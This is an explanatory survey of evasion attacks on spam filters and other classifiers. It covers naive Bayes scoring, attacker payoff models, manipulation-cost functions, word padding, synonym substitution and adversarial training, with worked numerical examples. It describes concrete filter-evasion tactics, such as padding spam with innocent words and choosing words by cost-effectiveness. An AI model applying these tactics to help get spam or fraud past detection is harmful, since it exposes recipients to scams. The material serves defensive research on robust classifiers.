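# Evasion attacks on classifiers as a trade-off between attack success and the cost of feature changes

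## Spam filters, features and attacks made after training

In an evasion attack, someone changes a malicious item so that an already trained classifier labels it innocent. The classifier is a program that sorts items into malicious and innocent by rules it has derived from labelled examples. Spammers, for example, edit a message until the filter lets it through, and fraudsters, network intruders and people who manipulate web-search rankings do much the same. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary whose changes carry a cost. A line of later research also treats the attacker as someone who weighs gain against cost.

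### From a message to a score

A filter's input is a list of measured properties, or features. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, treated every word in the training mail as a candidate feature. They represented a message as a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ), with a 1 for each word it contains and a 0 for each word it lacks, which discards word order. They kept the 500 features that carried the most information about whether a message was junk. Besides single words, their features included about 35 phrases, such as "only $", and about 20 other properties, such as the sender's type of domain and the hour of arrival (most junk came at night). Later filters kept far more features. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, used just under 290,000, taken from half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled.

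During training, a naive Bayes filter counts how often each feature value occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It then treats the features as independent of one another within each class, which is the "naive" part. That assumption lets it multiply the probabilities or, after taking logarithms, add them up:

score(x) = log [P(spam) / P(innocent)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | innocent)]

The total is the log odds that the message is spam. Words more common in spam raise it, and words more common in legitimate mail lower it. Lowd and Meek point out that this reduces the filter to a set of weights and a threshold. The maximum entropy filter, known in statistics as logistic regression, has the same form and differs only in how training sets the weights. Filters of this form are linear, so adding a given word changes the score by the same amount whatever else the message contains, which is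 convenient for both the filter's designer and an attacker.

The filter flags a message when its score exceeds the threshold. The distance by which it does so is the gap:

gap(x) = score(x) − threshold

An item with a positive gap gets flagged, and the attacker has to close the whole of it.

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Graham (2002) published word probabilities from his own mail. A message containing "sex" was spam with probability 0.97, and one containing "sexy" with probability 0.99. His rule starts from even odds, so the first term of the sum is zero, and the two words contribute about 3.5 and 4.6, for a total of 8.1, or a 99.97% chance of spam. His filter flagged anything above 0.9, which is 2.2 in log odds, so a message with no other evidence has a gap of about 5.9. The words "shortest" and "mandatory" each had a spam probability of 0.047, which contributes −3.0 per word. Adding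 both to the message, without removing "sex" or "sexy", lowers the score to just under the threshold.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is an innocent item that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a malicious item that it lets through. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives.

People who run mail filters worry far more about false positives than about missed spam. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett writes that a missed spam causes slight irritation, while a wrongly deleted message may be important and vanish without a trace. Fawcett also relays an argument from the technical head of a filtering company that once a filter catches even a little legitimate mail, the user has to start reading the spam folder, which defeats the filter's purpose. Sahami and colleagues therefore flagged a message only when its estimated probability of being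 spam was above 99.9%. The more effective of two filters presented at a 1998 conference caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives, and in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham gives those figures as the reason hardly anyone had adopted the method.

Dalvi and colleagues make the trade explicit by giving the filter's owner a utility for each outcome: 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a missed spam, and a much larger loss for a flagged innocent message. Flagging pays only when the odds of spam exceed

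[U(pass, innocent) − U(flag, innocent)] / [U(flag, spam) − U(pass, spam)]

and the logarithm of this ratio is the threshold. With a false-positive penalty of 10 the ratio is 11/2, or 5.5. They ran a naive Bayes filter at three penalties on Ling-Spam, a collection of mail from a linguistics mailing list, with no attacker at work:

| Penalty for a false positive | Odds of spam needed to flag | As a probability | Spam missed (of 481) | Innocent mail flagged (of 2,412) |
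|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 84.6% | 94 | 2 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 98.1% | 124 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 99.8% | 165 | 1 |

From the top row to the bottom, the filter lets through 71 more spam messages and blocks one fewer innocent message. The higher threshold that protects innocent mail also makes evasion easier, which the table doesn't show, because it shrinks the gap of every spam message and leaves the spammer less to change. Lowd and Meek set their filters to a false positive rate of 10% for most of their experiments, but when they briefly tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable to padding with innocent words.

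### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes the item being classified after the classifier has been trained, whereas a poisoning attack corrupts the training data and therefore the classifier itself. Nelson, Joseph and colleagues demonstrated poisoning on SpamBayes, a widely used open-source spam filter. They showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless, and that a more focused attack could stop a victim from receiving particular legitimate emails. The stage at which an attack happens is still one of the main divisions in the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute (2025).

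When a filter keeps learning, evasion is harder to separate from poisoning, the corruption of training data. Suppose a spammer pads a message with ordinary words and it gets through. The user marks it as spam, the filter retrains, and those words now count as slightly suspicious. The same message would then be an evasion attack on arrival and a mild poisoning attack once the filter trains on it. The filtering company Postini claimed that this effect caused false positives in practice, and *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) examines that claim. Models of evasion generally leave the effect out. Dalvi and colleagues, for instance, assume that the attacker has not tampered with the original training set.

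### How spammers reacted to statistical filters

Early spam was easy to catch with a simple rule. Fawcett recalls subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!" Once mail programs also began scanning the body of the message, spammers started disguising words with stray punctuation ("v.ia.g.ra"), accented letters, or HTML comments in the middle of "click". A person can still read the word, but a program looking for an exact match misses it. Some filters then began to remove these disguises before scanning and to count them as additional evidence of spam.

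A spammer can try to evade a filter that adds up evidence by including more words typical of legitimate mail or fewer recognizable spam words. Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* on a year of attempts at both, and disguising words had mostly backfired. His filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, because nobody writes "V1agra" in legitimate mail. A misspelling therefore helps only spammers who are among the first to use it. Splitting words into letters also backfired, since a lone "S" in the subject line scored 0.9427.

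The effect of adding innocent words to spam depends on which words are added. Graham thought random dictionary words would make roughly no difference overall. Lowd and Meek found that the average dictionary word made a message look more like spam to their filters, which they attributed to the amount of spam that already contained random words. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, got a different result with SpamBayes. They took one short spam and generated a thousand padded versions for each amount of padding. With 100 random dictionary words added, SpamBayes classified none of the thousand as legitimate but 978 as unsure. With 100 common English words added, it classified 943 as legitimate. A second filter, CRM114, caught every version in both tests. Because the tests used a single starting message, the exact counts don't mean much, but the advantage of common words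 over random ones on SpamBayes is too large to attribute to chance.

Lowd and Meek used only public collections of text to rank words by how much more often they occur in ordinary English than in spam. They then estimated how many of these words an attacker would have to add to get the median blocked spam through. With a list from old Reuters news stories, they estimated 112 words for a naive Bayes filter.

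The spammer's remaining option is to rewrite the pitch in blander language. Graham considered this the only disguise likely to work, but also the most expensive. Somebody has to write a mortgage offer without "mortgage" (0.9995), "lenders" (0.9862) or "refinance" (0.9612), and the result probably sells less. Graham said spam software couldn't do the rewriting because that would take AI. Language models can now do it cheaply, which greatly weakens his point about labour, but the blander pitch probably still sells less, whoever writes it.

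### Drift and deliberate change

Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett tracked weekly word frequencies in a 2002 archive. "Nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" jumped in week 18 with a wave of money-transfer fraud, and "christmas" rose late in the year. Data miners call this concept drift, and they try to follow it with learning methods that, for example, give recent examples more weight.

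Dalvi and colleagues object that these methods allow the process that generates the data to change over time, but don't allow the change to depend on the classifier. Christmas spam arrives in December whatever filter is running, but spammers pad their messages with words that the current filter treats as innocent. If the filter's weights change, the padding changes too. The filter's results on last month's mail are then a poor guide to its results on next month's, because spammers padded last month's mail to get past the old weights.

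Retraining still helps. Graham was hopeful about Bayesian filters because they pick up "c0ck" as soon as spammers start using it. In preliminary tests, Lowd and Meek found frequent retraining effective against padding, especially when they duplicated the newest examples to give them more weight. But designers can't retrain a filter on a new trick until somebody has received an example of it. To anticipate the trick, they need a model of the spammer.

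### What a model of the attacker has to specify

Such a model starts with the attacker's goal. An OECD summary of the NIST taxonomy sorts goals by whether the attacker targets the system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data. An ordinary spammer attacks integrity, because he wants the filter to pass messages it should flag and doesn't care whether other people's mail gets through. Wittel and Wu add that he wants to keep as much of his message as possible and to reach many people with little effort.

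A model of evasion must also specify what the spammer knows. Dalvi and colleagues assume that he knows everything, including the filter's probabilities and its owner's utilities, and they concede that this is unlikely in practice. At the other extreme, he can only guess. Between the two, a spammer with an account on the target system can send himself test messages and see which arrive. The assumption can change which filter looks safer. Lowd and Meek rescaled their filters' weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the blocking threshold. The strongest innocent word was then worth −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes, so getting that message through would take two words as strong as the first or eight as strong as the second. An attacker who knows the weights would therefore find the maximum entropy filter easier to evade, even though it was the more accurate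 of the two on unaltered mail. Attackers working from guessed word lists, however, found naive Bayes somewhat easier overall. Guessing is harder when each filter is trained on one person's mail. Graham's own mail was full of the word "Lisp", which worked almost like a password, but a spammer writing to millions of strangers cannot find such a word for each of them.

A spammer can alter only his own messages. He may be limited to appending words, or he may also be able to swap existing words for synonyms. Some features can hardly be changed, because nearly every spam has to include a link or some other way to respond. Graham singled out the link as the hardest part for the spammer to change.

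The last quantity is the manipulation cost, c(x, x′), which is what the attacker loses by turning item x into item x′. It includes effort, money and any loss of effect. Graham described spammers as businessmen whose response rates are at best 15 per million, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue, and who can survive on those rates only because sending costs them almost nothing. With margins this thin, a modest increase in effort or a slightly duller pitch can make a mailing not worth sending. Wittel and Wu expected spammers to adopt a new method only if the gain seemed greater than the effort.

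The attacker weighs the cost of each possible change against how much it narrows the gap between the message's spam score and the filter's threshold. If the gap is wide enough, there may be no changes worth making.

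## The attacker's payoff: the gain from getting through minus the cost of changes

Whether a change is worth making depends on what the attacker earns when the item gets through. Dalvi and colleagues set those earnings against the manipulation cost in a single payoff. Let C be the classifier, A(x) the item the attacker sends in place of x, and y the item's true class. The attacker's expected payoff is then

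U_A = Σ P(x, y) × [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

where the sum runs over every possible item and both classes. P(x, y) is the probability that item x of class y turns up. The first term in the brackets is what the attacker gets from the classifier's verdict on the item he actually sends. W(x, A(x)) is their symbol for the manipulation cost c(x, A(x)), which they calculate by adding up the costs of the individual feature changes.

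Innocent items contribute nothing to this sum. The attacker cannot alter them, and Dalvi and colleagues assume that he doesn't care what happens to them. For a malicious item he gets a positive utility if it passes and a negative one if the classifier flags it. The difference between the two is the gain from evasion:

gain = U_A(pass, malicious) − U_A(flag, malicious)

### When an edit pays

Each item has its own term in the sum, so a spammer can decide about his messages one at a time. If the filter already passes a message, any edit is a waste. If the filter flags it, he can leave it alone and take U_A(flag, malicious). An edited version that the filter still flags brings him the same utility minus the cost of editing, so he never wants that. An edited version that passes brings him U_A(pass, malicious) − c(x, x′), which is highest for the cheapest such version. That leaves one comparison,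 between the cheapest version that passes and the original. He edits if

minimum evasion cost < gain from evasion

and otherwise sends the message unchanged, and the filter blocks it.

Only the difference between the two utilities affects this decision, so a spammer with utilities of 6 and 0 makes the same edits as one with 4 and −2. If the minimum evasion cost is 5, the second spammer gets 4 − 5 = −1 by editing and −2 by leaving the message alone, so he edits and still takes a loss. A real spammer would rather not send the message, but the model doesn't include that option. The problem doesn't arise in Dalvi and colleagues' spam experiment, where a blocked message is worth 0 to the spammer and a delivered one is worth 20.

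### A message with four possible edits

Suppose a spammer has a message with a gap of 5 and can choose from four edits. Rewording the offer lowers the score by 3 and costs 4. Padding the message with innocent words lowers it by 2 and costs 1. Cutting a spam word lowers it by 2 and costs 2, and changing the subject line lowers it by 1 and costs 1. The filter is linear, so the effects add up. It flags only messages with a gap above zero, so lowering the score by exactly 5 gets the message through.

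Seven of the sixteen possible combinations get the message through. The table gives the payoffs for some of the combinations, where a blocked message is worth 0.

| Edits | Fall in score | Verdict | Cost | Payoff with a gain of 6 | Payoff with a gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pad, cut | 4 | Flagged | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Pad, cut, subject line | 5 | Passes | 4 | 2 | −1 |
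| Reword, pad | 5 | Passes | 5 | 1 | −2 |
| Reword, pad, subject line | 6 | Passes | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| All four | 8 | Passes | 8 | −2 | −5 |

The lowest-cost way to get the message through combines padding, cutting and a new subject line, at a cost of 4. Rewording has the largest effect of any single edit, but it also costs the most per point, and the spammer does better without it. A spammer with a gain of 6 makes the three edits and nets 2, while one with a gain of 3 makes none. The filter couldn't have caught the edited message in either case, and it blocks the second spammer only because evading it would cost him more than he would gain.

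The second row shows how sharply the payoff depends on the threshold. A spammer who pads and cuts closes four fifths of the gap to the threshold but gains nothing, because the message is still blocked. The next edit adds 1 to the cost and brings the whole gain.

Research on strategic classification, in which people change their own features to win a favourable decision such as a loan, uses nearly the same payoff. In the standard version, as *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes it, a person maximises the verdict, which is +1 or −1, minus λ times the manipulation cost. Moving the verdict from −1 to +1 always gains 2, so a change that does this is worth making if it costs less than 2/λ.

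### Three ways to state the attacker's problem

Much of the literature on evasion leaves the gain out. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, model an attacker who wants the lowest-cost item that the classifier passes. They measure cost from the message that makes the best sales pitch, so a loss of persuasiveness counts as a cost. They didn't need a gain because they were asking how many test messages an attacker must send to find a low-cost evasion when he can't see the filter's weights. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, calculate this minimum cost for phishing websites. Their costs represent difficulty, and a change that the site's operator can make within a day counts as one unit.

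Another approach limits how much the attacker may change an item and has him get as far past the classifier as he can. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) has the attacker minimise the classifier's score while staying within a maximum distance of the original item, which represents his effort. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) sorts current evasion attacks into those that look for the smallest change that works and those that, as here, do as much as they can within a fixed limit.

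Here is what each attacker does with the four-edit message:

| Gain and budget | Maximises gain minus cost | Minimises the cost of passing | Seeks the lowest score within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 6, budget 4 | Pad, cut, subject line | Pad, cut, subject line | Pad, cut, subject line |
| Gain 6, budget 6 | Pad, cut, subject line | Pad, cut, subject line | Reword, pad, subject line |
| Gain 3, budget 3 | No edits | Pad, cut, subject line | Pad, cut (still flagged) |

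The payoff-maximiser and the cost-minimiser make the same change whenever the minimum evasion cost is below the gain. When it is above the gain, the cost-minimiser still makes the change, because his problem sets no limit on cost. Anyone who has calculated the minimum cost can easily correct for this by comparing it with a plausible gain. For example, Allagan and colleagues report the share of detected phishing sites whose minimum evasion cost exceeds a budget B. If B equals the gain, this is also the share that a payoff-maximising attacker would leave unchanged, apart from ties.

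A cost budget can also represent the attacker's gain. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) considers an attacker who goes ahead only if gain minus cost is at least some margin τ. If every version of an item brings the same gain g, this condition becomes c(x, x′) ≤ g − τ, which is a cost budget for that item. An attacker with a gain of 6 who is willing to break even therefore gets the same messages through as one with a budget of 6. The two may edit the messages differently, because the attacker with a budget gains nothing by leaving part of it unspent. When the threshold is known, an edited message passes with probability 0 or 1, so every passing version within the budget is equally good to him. Choosing the version with the lowest score breaks the tie, but in the second row it leads him to spend 6 when 4 would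 be enough.

An attacker may have good reason to change an item more than is needed to cross the classifier's threshold. Biggio and colleagues argue that a defender can easily stop items that only just cross the threshold by adjusting it slightly. Extra changes may also help an attack built on a substitute classifier work against the real one. According to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), items that one classifier misjudges with high confidence are more likely to fool another, though they require more changes.

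An attacker who maximises his payoff can take this into account too. Suppose the spammer thinks there is a probability q that the threshold is one point lower than he believed. Lowering the score by 6 instead of 5 raises his minimum cost by 2, but it still gets him the gain if the threshold is lower, so it is the better plan if q × gain exceeds 2. The two plans are equally good at q = 1/6 if the gain is 12, and at q = 1/3 if the gain is 6, although in the second case neither plan makes a profit at that probability.

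The formulations diverge further when the edits change the value of a success. In Kireev and colleagues' example of card fraud, getting a $2,000 transaction past the detector may be far more profitable than getting a $200 one through. Suppose a fraudster can evade the detector either by cutting the amount from $2,000 to $200, which takes no effort, or by spending $300 on a different phone. If he minimises his spending, he cuts the amount and makes $200, but if he maximises profit, he buys the phone and makes $1,700. If the lost $1,800 counts as a manipulation cost, as a weaker sales pitch does for Lowd and Meek, both approaches choose the phone. This doesn't work when a change makes the item more valuable, because the change might then need a negative cost, which these models don't allow.

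Kireev and colleagues also trained classifiers to resist either attackers with a fixed budget or attackers seeking a profit, then tested each classifier against both. On a set of home-loan applications, training against fixed budgets did little to stop the profit-seekers, and at one budget setting it increased their profit. Training against profit-seekers gave some protection against both.

### When looking more innocent is worth more

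In Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, the attacker's reward grows with how innocent the item looks. He solves

min over x′ of min(0, f(x′)) + c(x′, x)

where f is the score measured from the threshold, so that f(x) is the gap. As long as f is positive the classifier flags the item, the first term is zero, and the attacker has only his costs. Once f is negative, every further point is worth one unit to him. He receives no lump sum for crossing the threshold, and an item that barely passes is worth almost nothing.

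The graded reward changes what the attacker does with the four-edit message. At the original costs, no set of edits is worth making, since even all four get him only 3 points past the threshold at a cost of 8. If every edit cost a tenth as much, he would make all four, for a payoff of 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. Dalvi and colleagues' attacker, with his gain of 6, would still stop after padding, cutting and changing the subject line. The graded reward makes most sense where a better score brings more business, as it might for someone manipulating search rankings. For a spammer who only needs the message delivered, it is at best a rough way to allow for uncertainty about the threshold.

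The objective is hard to minimise because an attacker who is still above the threshold gets no credit for moving towards it. Staying put and evading can both be better than anything in between, so a method that improves the item step by step may never leave the starting point. Li and colleagues therefore replace the objective with a simpler one:

min over x′ of f(x′) + c(x′, x)

Now a fall in f from 5 to 4 adds as much to the attacker's payoff as a fall from −1 to −2. If f is convex (a linear filter is the simplest case), the features are continuous and the cost is strictly convex, the problem has a single solution that standard methods find quickly. To rule out changes that lower f without affecting whether the attacker gets through, Li and colleagues have him keep the original if it already passes and return to it if the solution is still flagged.

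They prove that when a profitable evasion exists, the shortcut of minimizing the simpler objective also minimizes the original one. Leaving a flagged item alone scores 0 on the original objective, so a profitable evasion must score below 0. The two objectives are equal for any item that passes. The simpler objective is at least 0 for any item still flagged, so such an item cannot be its minimum.

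Li and colleagues also claim that, in the convex case, their procedure always returns the original item if no evasion is worth its cost. Their proof doesn't cover that situation, and a filter with one feature is a counterexample. Suppose the score equals the feature's value, the item starts at 5, and a change costs one twelfth of its square. The simpler objective is lowest at −1, a change of 6 that costs 36/12 = 3. The objective's value there is 2, compared with 5 for the original item. The new item passes, so the procedure returns it. Under the original objective, however, evasion is worth only 1, so the attacker would have done better to leave the item unchanged.

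A third check fixes this by accepting the change only if f(x′) + c(x′, x) is below zero. Without it, the simulated attacker evades more often than a rational one would. Li and colleagues retrain the classifier on these simulated attacks, so it learns to resist some that a rational attacker wouldn't make. The practical effect may be small, since they report that their results were not particularly sensitive to the choice of attack model.

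### Attackers who only want to do damage

All of these attackers want something for themselves, and the classifier is in the way. Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, puts such evaders in a category of their own, apart from attackers who seize or destroy assets and those who profit when cooperation fails. A good deal of work on classifiers assumes a different opponent, who wants to make the classifier's loss as large as possible. Training against him means choosing the classifier that solves

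min over classifiers of E[max over allowed changes of the classifier's loss]

The worst-case attacker's interests are exactly opposed to those of the filter's owner, unlike a spammer's. A missed spam that sells nothing hurts the owner without helping the spammer. Owners also mind a blocked innocent message far more than a missed spam, so an attacker who wanted to hurt them would target innocent mail first if he could alter it, but a spammer has no interest in it. With the four-edit message, the worst-case attacker evades the filter whenever the limits on his changes allow it, whether the gain is 6 or 3.

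Assuming the worst guarantees that no attacker limited to the same changes can do more damage, whatever his goal, so the defender doesn't have to estimate anyone's gain. The defender still has to decide which changes to allow, and Kireev and colleagues point out that choosing this limit takes knowledge of the application, just as estimating costs does.

The price is accuracy when the attacker is milder or absent. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, measured it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 93.1% of unaltered images correctly. The same type of network trained against a worst-case attacker managed 79.8% on unaltered images and 45.5% under worst-case attack. They then trained a network against attackers who benefit only when an animal passes for a vehicle or a vehicle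 for an animal:

| Trained against | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy against animal–vehicle attackers | Accuracy against worst-case attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case attackers | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Animal–vehicle attackers | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |

Knowing what the attacker wanted improved results by five or six points, and being wrong about it reduced them by twelve. In Ehrenberg and colleagues' experiment, changes have no cost to the attacker and only have to stay within a fixed size. The experiment therefore measures the value of knowing which errors an attacker wants, which is already obvious for a spam filter. A payoff model is useful for a filter because it adds an upper limit on the cost a spammer will accept.

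Without such a limit, a model can produce unrealistically strong attackers. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) notes that some game models produce an adversary whose items are indistinguishable from legitimate ones. Real spam and fraudulent bank transactions are unlikely to be that well disguised, and a classifier trained against such an adversary performs worse. Allagan and colleagues similarly criticise worst-case models for ignoring how an attacker with ordinary economic motives would behave.

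Biggio and colleagues have the opposite complaint, that realistic constraints are too complex to build into existing game models. Someone hiding malware in a PDF file, for instance, can't remove content, and adding content may change several features at once. They instead simulated attacks under explicit limits and measured how quickly each classifier's performance fell as they loosened those limits.

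A defender can also misjudge the payoffs. If the defender puts the spammer's gain at 3 when it is really 6, the four-edit message will seem to be no threat and will get through. Overestimating the gain is less dangerous, since it leads the defender to guard against an edit the spammer wouldn't have made. For this reason Kireev and colleagues advise defenders to work with a lower bound on the attacker's costs. A classifier that withstands an attacker with those costs also withstands one with higher costs. The same reasoning favours a high estimate of the gain. But a defender who keeps lowering the costs and raising the gain ends up preparing for an attacker who will make any available change, and the classifier loses accuracy as a result.

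## What it costs to change a feature

To put a lower bound on the attacker's costs, a defender needs to roughly estimate the labour, the money and the loss of effect. Delay is also a cost, since the attacker earns nothing in the meantime, and Allagan and colleagues' phishing costs partly measure it. Dalvi and colleagues are considering the loss of effect when they assume that no spammer will edit his emails so heavily that they no longer help to sell his product.

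Suppose a spammer pays $50 to have a new pitch written and sends it to a million people. At 15 responses per million, the best rate Graham reported, and an assumed profit of $20 per response, the original pitch would earn $300 if every copy got through. If the new pitch draws a third fewer responses, the spammer loses $100 in profit on top of the $50. With ten million recipients, the lost profit rises to $1,000, while the labour still costs $50. For a bulk mailer, lost profit is therefore probably the larger part of the cost, and it is also the hardest part for an outsider to observe.

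### Prices per word, per character and per feature

The simplest cost function counts each word added, removed or disguised as one unit. Lowd and Meek used it to measure how much a spammer would have to change a message if he could send test messages to their Hotmail-trained filters. Against naive Bayes, the median was 23 words when he could choose from a dictionary of 23,000, and 34 when he could use only the 1,000 most common. Against the maximum entropy filter, the medians were 10 and 12. These medians exclude runs in which the search never started, which were 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy. The medians are useful for comparing filters, but they don't measure how hard it is for a spammer to make 23 changes.

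Dalvi and colleagues also tried a cost of 0.1 per added character, to model a spammer who pays by the amount of data he sends. Adding "shortest" then costs 0.8 and adding "mandatory" costs 0.9. This also changes which words he should pick. In Graham's filter, "shortest" lowers the score by 3, which is 3.75 points per unit of cost. A four-letter word that lowers the score by only 2 costs 0.4, which is 5 points per unit, so it is a better choice than "shortest" unless every word costs the same.

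In a third scenario, the spammer can't add anything but can replace words with synonyms at a cost of one unit each. With a gain of 20, he can add about 20 words, add 200 characters or swap 20 synonyms before the cost exceeds the gain. The naive Bayes filter with the lowest false-positive penalty missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add words, 477 when he was charged by the character and 408 when he could only swap synonyms. A synonym costs the same as an added word, but the spammer has fewer possible edits because he can change only words that are already in the message and have a suitable replacement.

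Most later work uses a weighted sum:

c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

Here cᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Lowd and Meek expect the product's name to have a larger weight than most other words. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, suggest the same for the web address that the spammer wants people to visit. Here is an example with invented weights:

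| Feature | Before | After | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| "refinance" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| An innocent word | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exclamation marks | 6 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |

The total is 3.5. If every weight were one, it would be 6, mostly from the exclamation marks, which the spammer hardly cares about.

The absolute value in the formula assigns the same cost to adding a feature as to removing it. This assumption is doubtful for malware, where additions usually leave the program working but deletions can break it. Dalvi and colleagues' more general notation, Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ), allows additions and removals to have different costs.

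### Swapping one word for another

A weighted sum treats the cost of several changes as the total of their separate costs. The simplest case where this fails is replacing a word with a synonym. If a filter records which words are present, writing "cash" instead of "money" changes two features, because one word is removed and another is added. With unit weights, that costs 2. But removing "money" makes the spammer's message less effective only if no equivalent word replaces it.

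Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), call this cross-substitution. They group each feature i with its acceptable substitutes in a class Fᵢ and define the cost as

c(x, x′) = Σᵢ min { aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢ| : j in Fᵢ, xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ }

where aᵢ is the feature's importance to the attacker. For each word, the formula picks out the members of its class whose presence has changed and takes the one whose new value is closest to the word's old value. After the swap, "cash" is present, as "money" used to be, and "money" is absent, as "cash" used to be. Both terms are zero and the swap is free. Deleting "money" without a substitute still costs its full weight.

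In Dalvi and colleagues' synonym scenario, the same swap costs 1, because the features are positions in the message and only one position has changed. Depending on which cost applies, a spammer with a gain of 5 could profitably make two swaps at a cost of 2 each, four at a cost of 1 each, or any number if they are free. The true cost is presumably small but above zero, since few synonyms are perfect.

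Li and Vorobeychik used the Enron email collection to simulate attackers who could replace a word with a substitute that differs by a letter or two ("claerance" for "clearance"). Evasion had a considerably lower cost under their cost function than under the weighted sum, and the difference grew with the number of substitutes per word. They conclude that a defender who relies on distance between feature vectors will underestimate how many spammers can evade detection.

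Substitution can also become more effective when designers remove features from a filter, which they routinely do because a filter with too many features can learn chance patterns in its training data. Suppose "money" adds 2 to the score and "cash" adds 1.5. Replacing "money" with "cash" lowers the score by only 0.5. If the designer has removed "cash" from the filter, the same replacement lowers the score by 2.

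Li and Vorobeychik tested how the number of features affects a classifier's error under attack. They trained four types of classifier on Enron, Ling-Spam and a set of internet advertisements, varied the number of features (from 5 to 1,000 for Enron), and had simulated attackers try to evade each version. They report that reaching the lowest error tended to take more features under attack than without it. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error.

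One referee wasn't persuaded about the number of features, writing in the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper that most of the graphs seem to show no shift. Li and Vorobeychik replied that many of the error curves have a flat stretch, that they had taken the smallest number of features reaching the minimum, and that they didn't claim the effect was universal. But on a flat curve, a tiny difference in error can move the minimum a long way, so the graphs are weak evidence for a general rule. Another referee noticed that attackers with the same budget did only slightly more damage when substitution had a low cost. Li and Vorobeychik answered that one- and two-letter changes produce small classes, and that larger classes make a bigger difference.

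One remedy is to merge each class into a single feature that records whether any of its members is present, so that swapping one member for another leaves the feature unchanged. This often beat two existing game-theoretic defences on Enron but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. Li and Vorobeychik's game-based defence did better than all the alternatives they tested.

Additivity also fails when changes cost more together than the sum of their separate costs. The referee who doubted the graphs pointed out that after enough substitutions not even gullible readers would take a message seriously, and suggested a non-linear cost. Suppose k substitutions cost k²/10. One substitution then costs 0.1 and ten cost 10, but a defender who multiplies the cost of one by ten gets 1.

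### Indirect routes and unknown weights

Dalvi and colleagues also assume the triangle inequality, which here means that changing x directly into x″ never costs more than changing it into x′ first and then into x″. They need this assumption to work out efficiently which spam messages might have been changed into a given innocent-looking one. They justify it on the grounds that the attacker can always go by way of x′.

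Changing a word directly takes no more labour than changing it in two steps, but it can lose more of the message's effect, because customers see only the final message. A spammer offering a "free" watch could call it "gratuitous" without changing the meaning much, and somebody complaining of "gratuitous" violence could call it "needless". Each of these swaps costs one unit, but changing "free" directly to "needless" would cost the spammer most of his sales. Dalvi and colleagues' synonym scenario has the same difficulty. A word there can change only into one of its synonyms, so it cannot change directly into a synonym's synonym that is not also its own, even though two permitted steps would get there. They nevertheless describe the costs in all three scenarios as metrics, which implies that the triangle inequality holds.

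Costs that rise with the square of the change also violate the triangle inequality. If a change costs one twelfth of its square, a change of 6 costs 3, but two successive changes of 3 cost only 0.75 each, or 1.5 in total.

The models also take the weights as known, which Dalvi and colleagues defend as an idealisation of the rough guesses each side could make about the other. A wrong guess can lead the defender to expect changes to the wrong features. Suppose the spammer must lower the score by 4 to close the gap. Removing the product's name lowers it by 4, and removing any of four ordinary words lowers it by 1 at a cost of 1. If the name's weight is 10, he removes the four words. If its weight is only 2, perhaps because his link leads to a page that names the product anyway, he removes the name, and a defender who assumes the weight is 10 will wrongly expect him to remove the words.

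Li and Vorobeychik told their referees that nobody yet knew how to express response rate as a function of an email's content, and that work on the economics of spam by Stefan Savage's group at the University of California, San Diego, might help. Without such a function, a defender has to guess the weights, and a spammer can learn them only by sending messages and counting sales.

### Changed numbers and working files

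All of these functions assign costs to changes in feature values, but the attacker has to change the message or file from which the classifier's software computes those values. Computing features from a file is easy, but it may be impossible to make a file that has a given set of features. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of adding an object to a malicious PDF. This makes the file larger, so a feature vector with the new object and a smaller file size may not correspond to any file that could be made.

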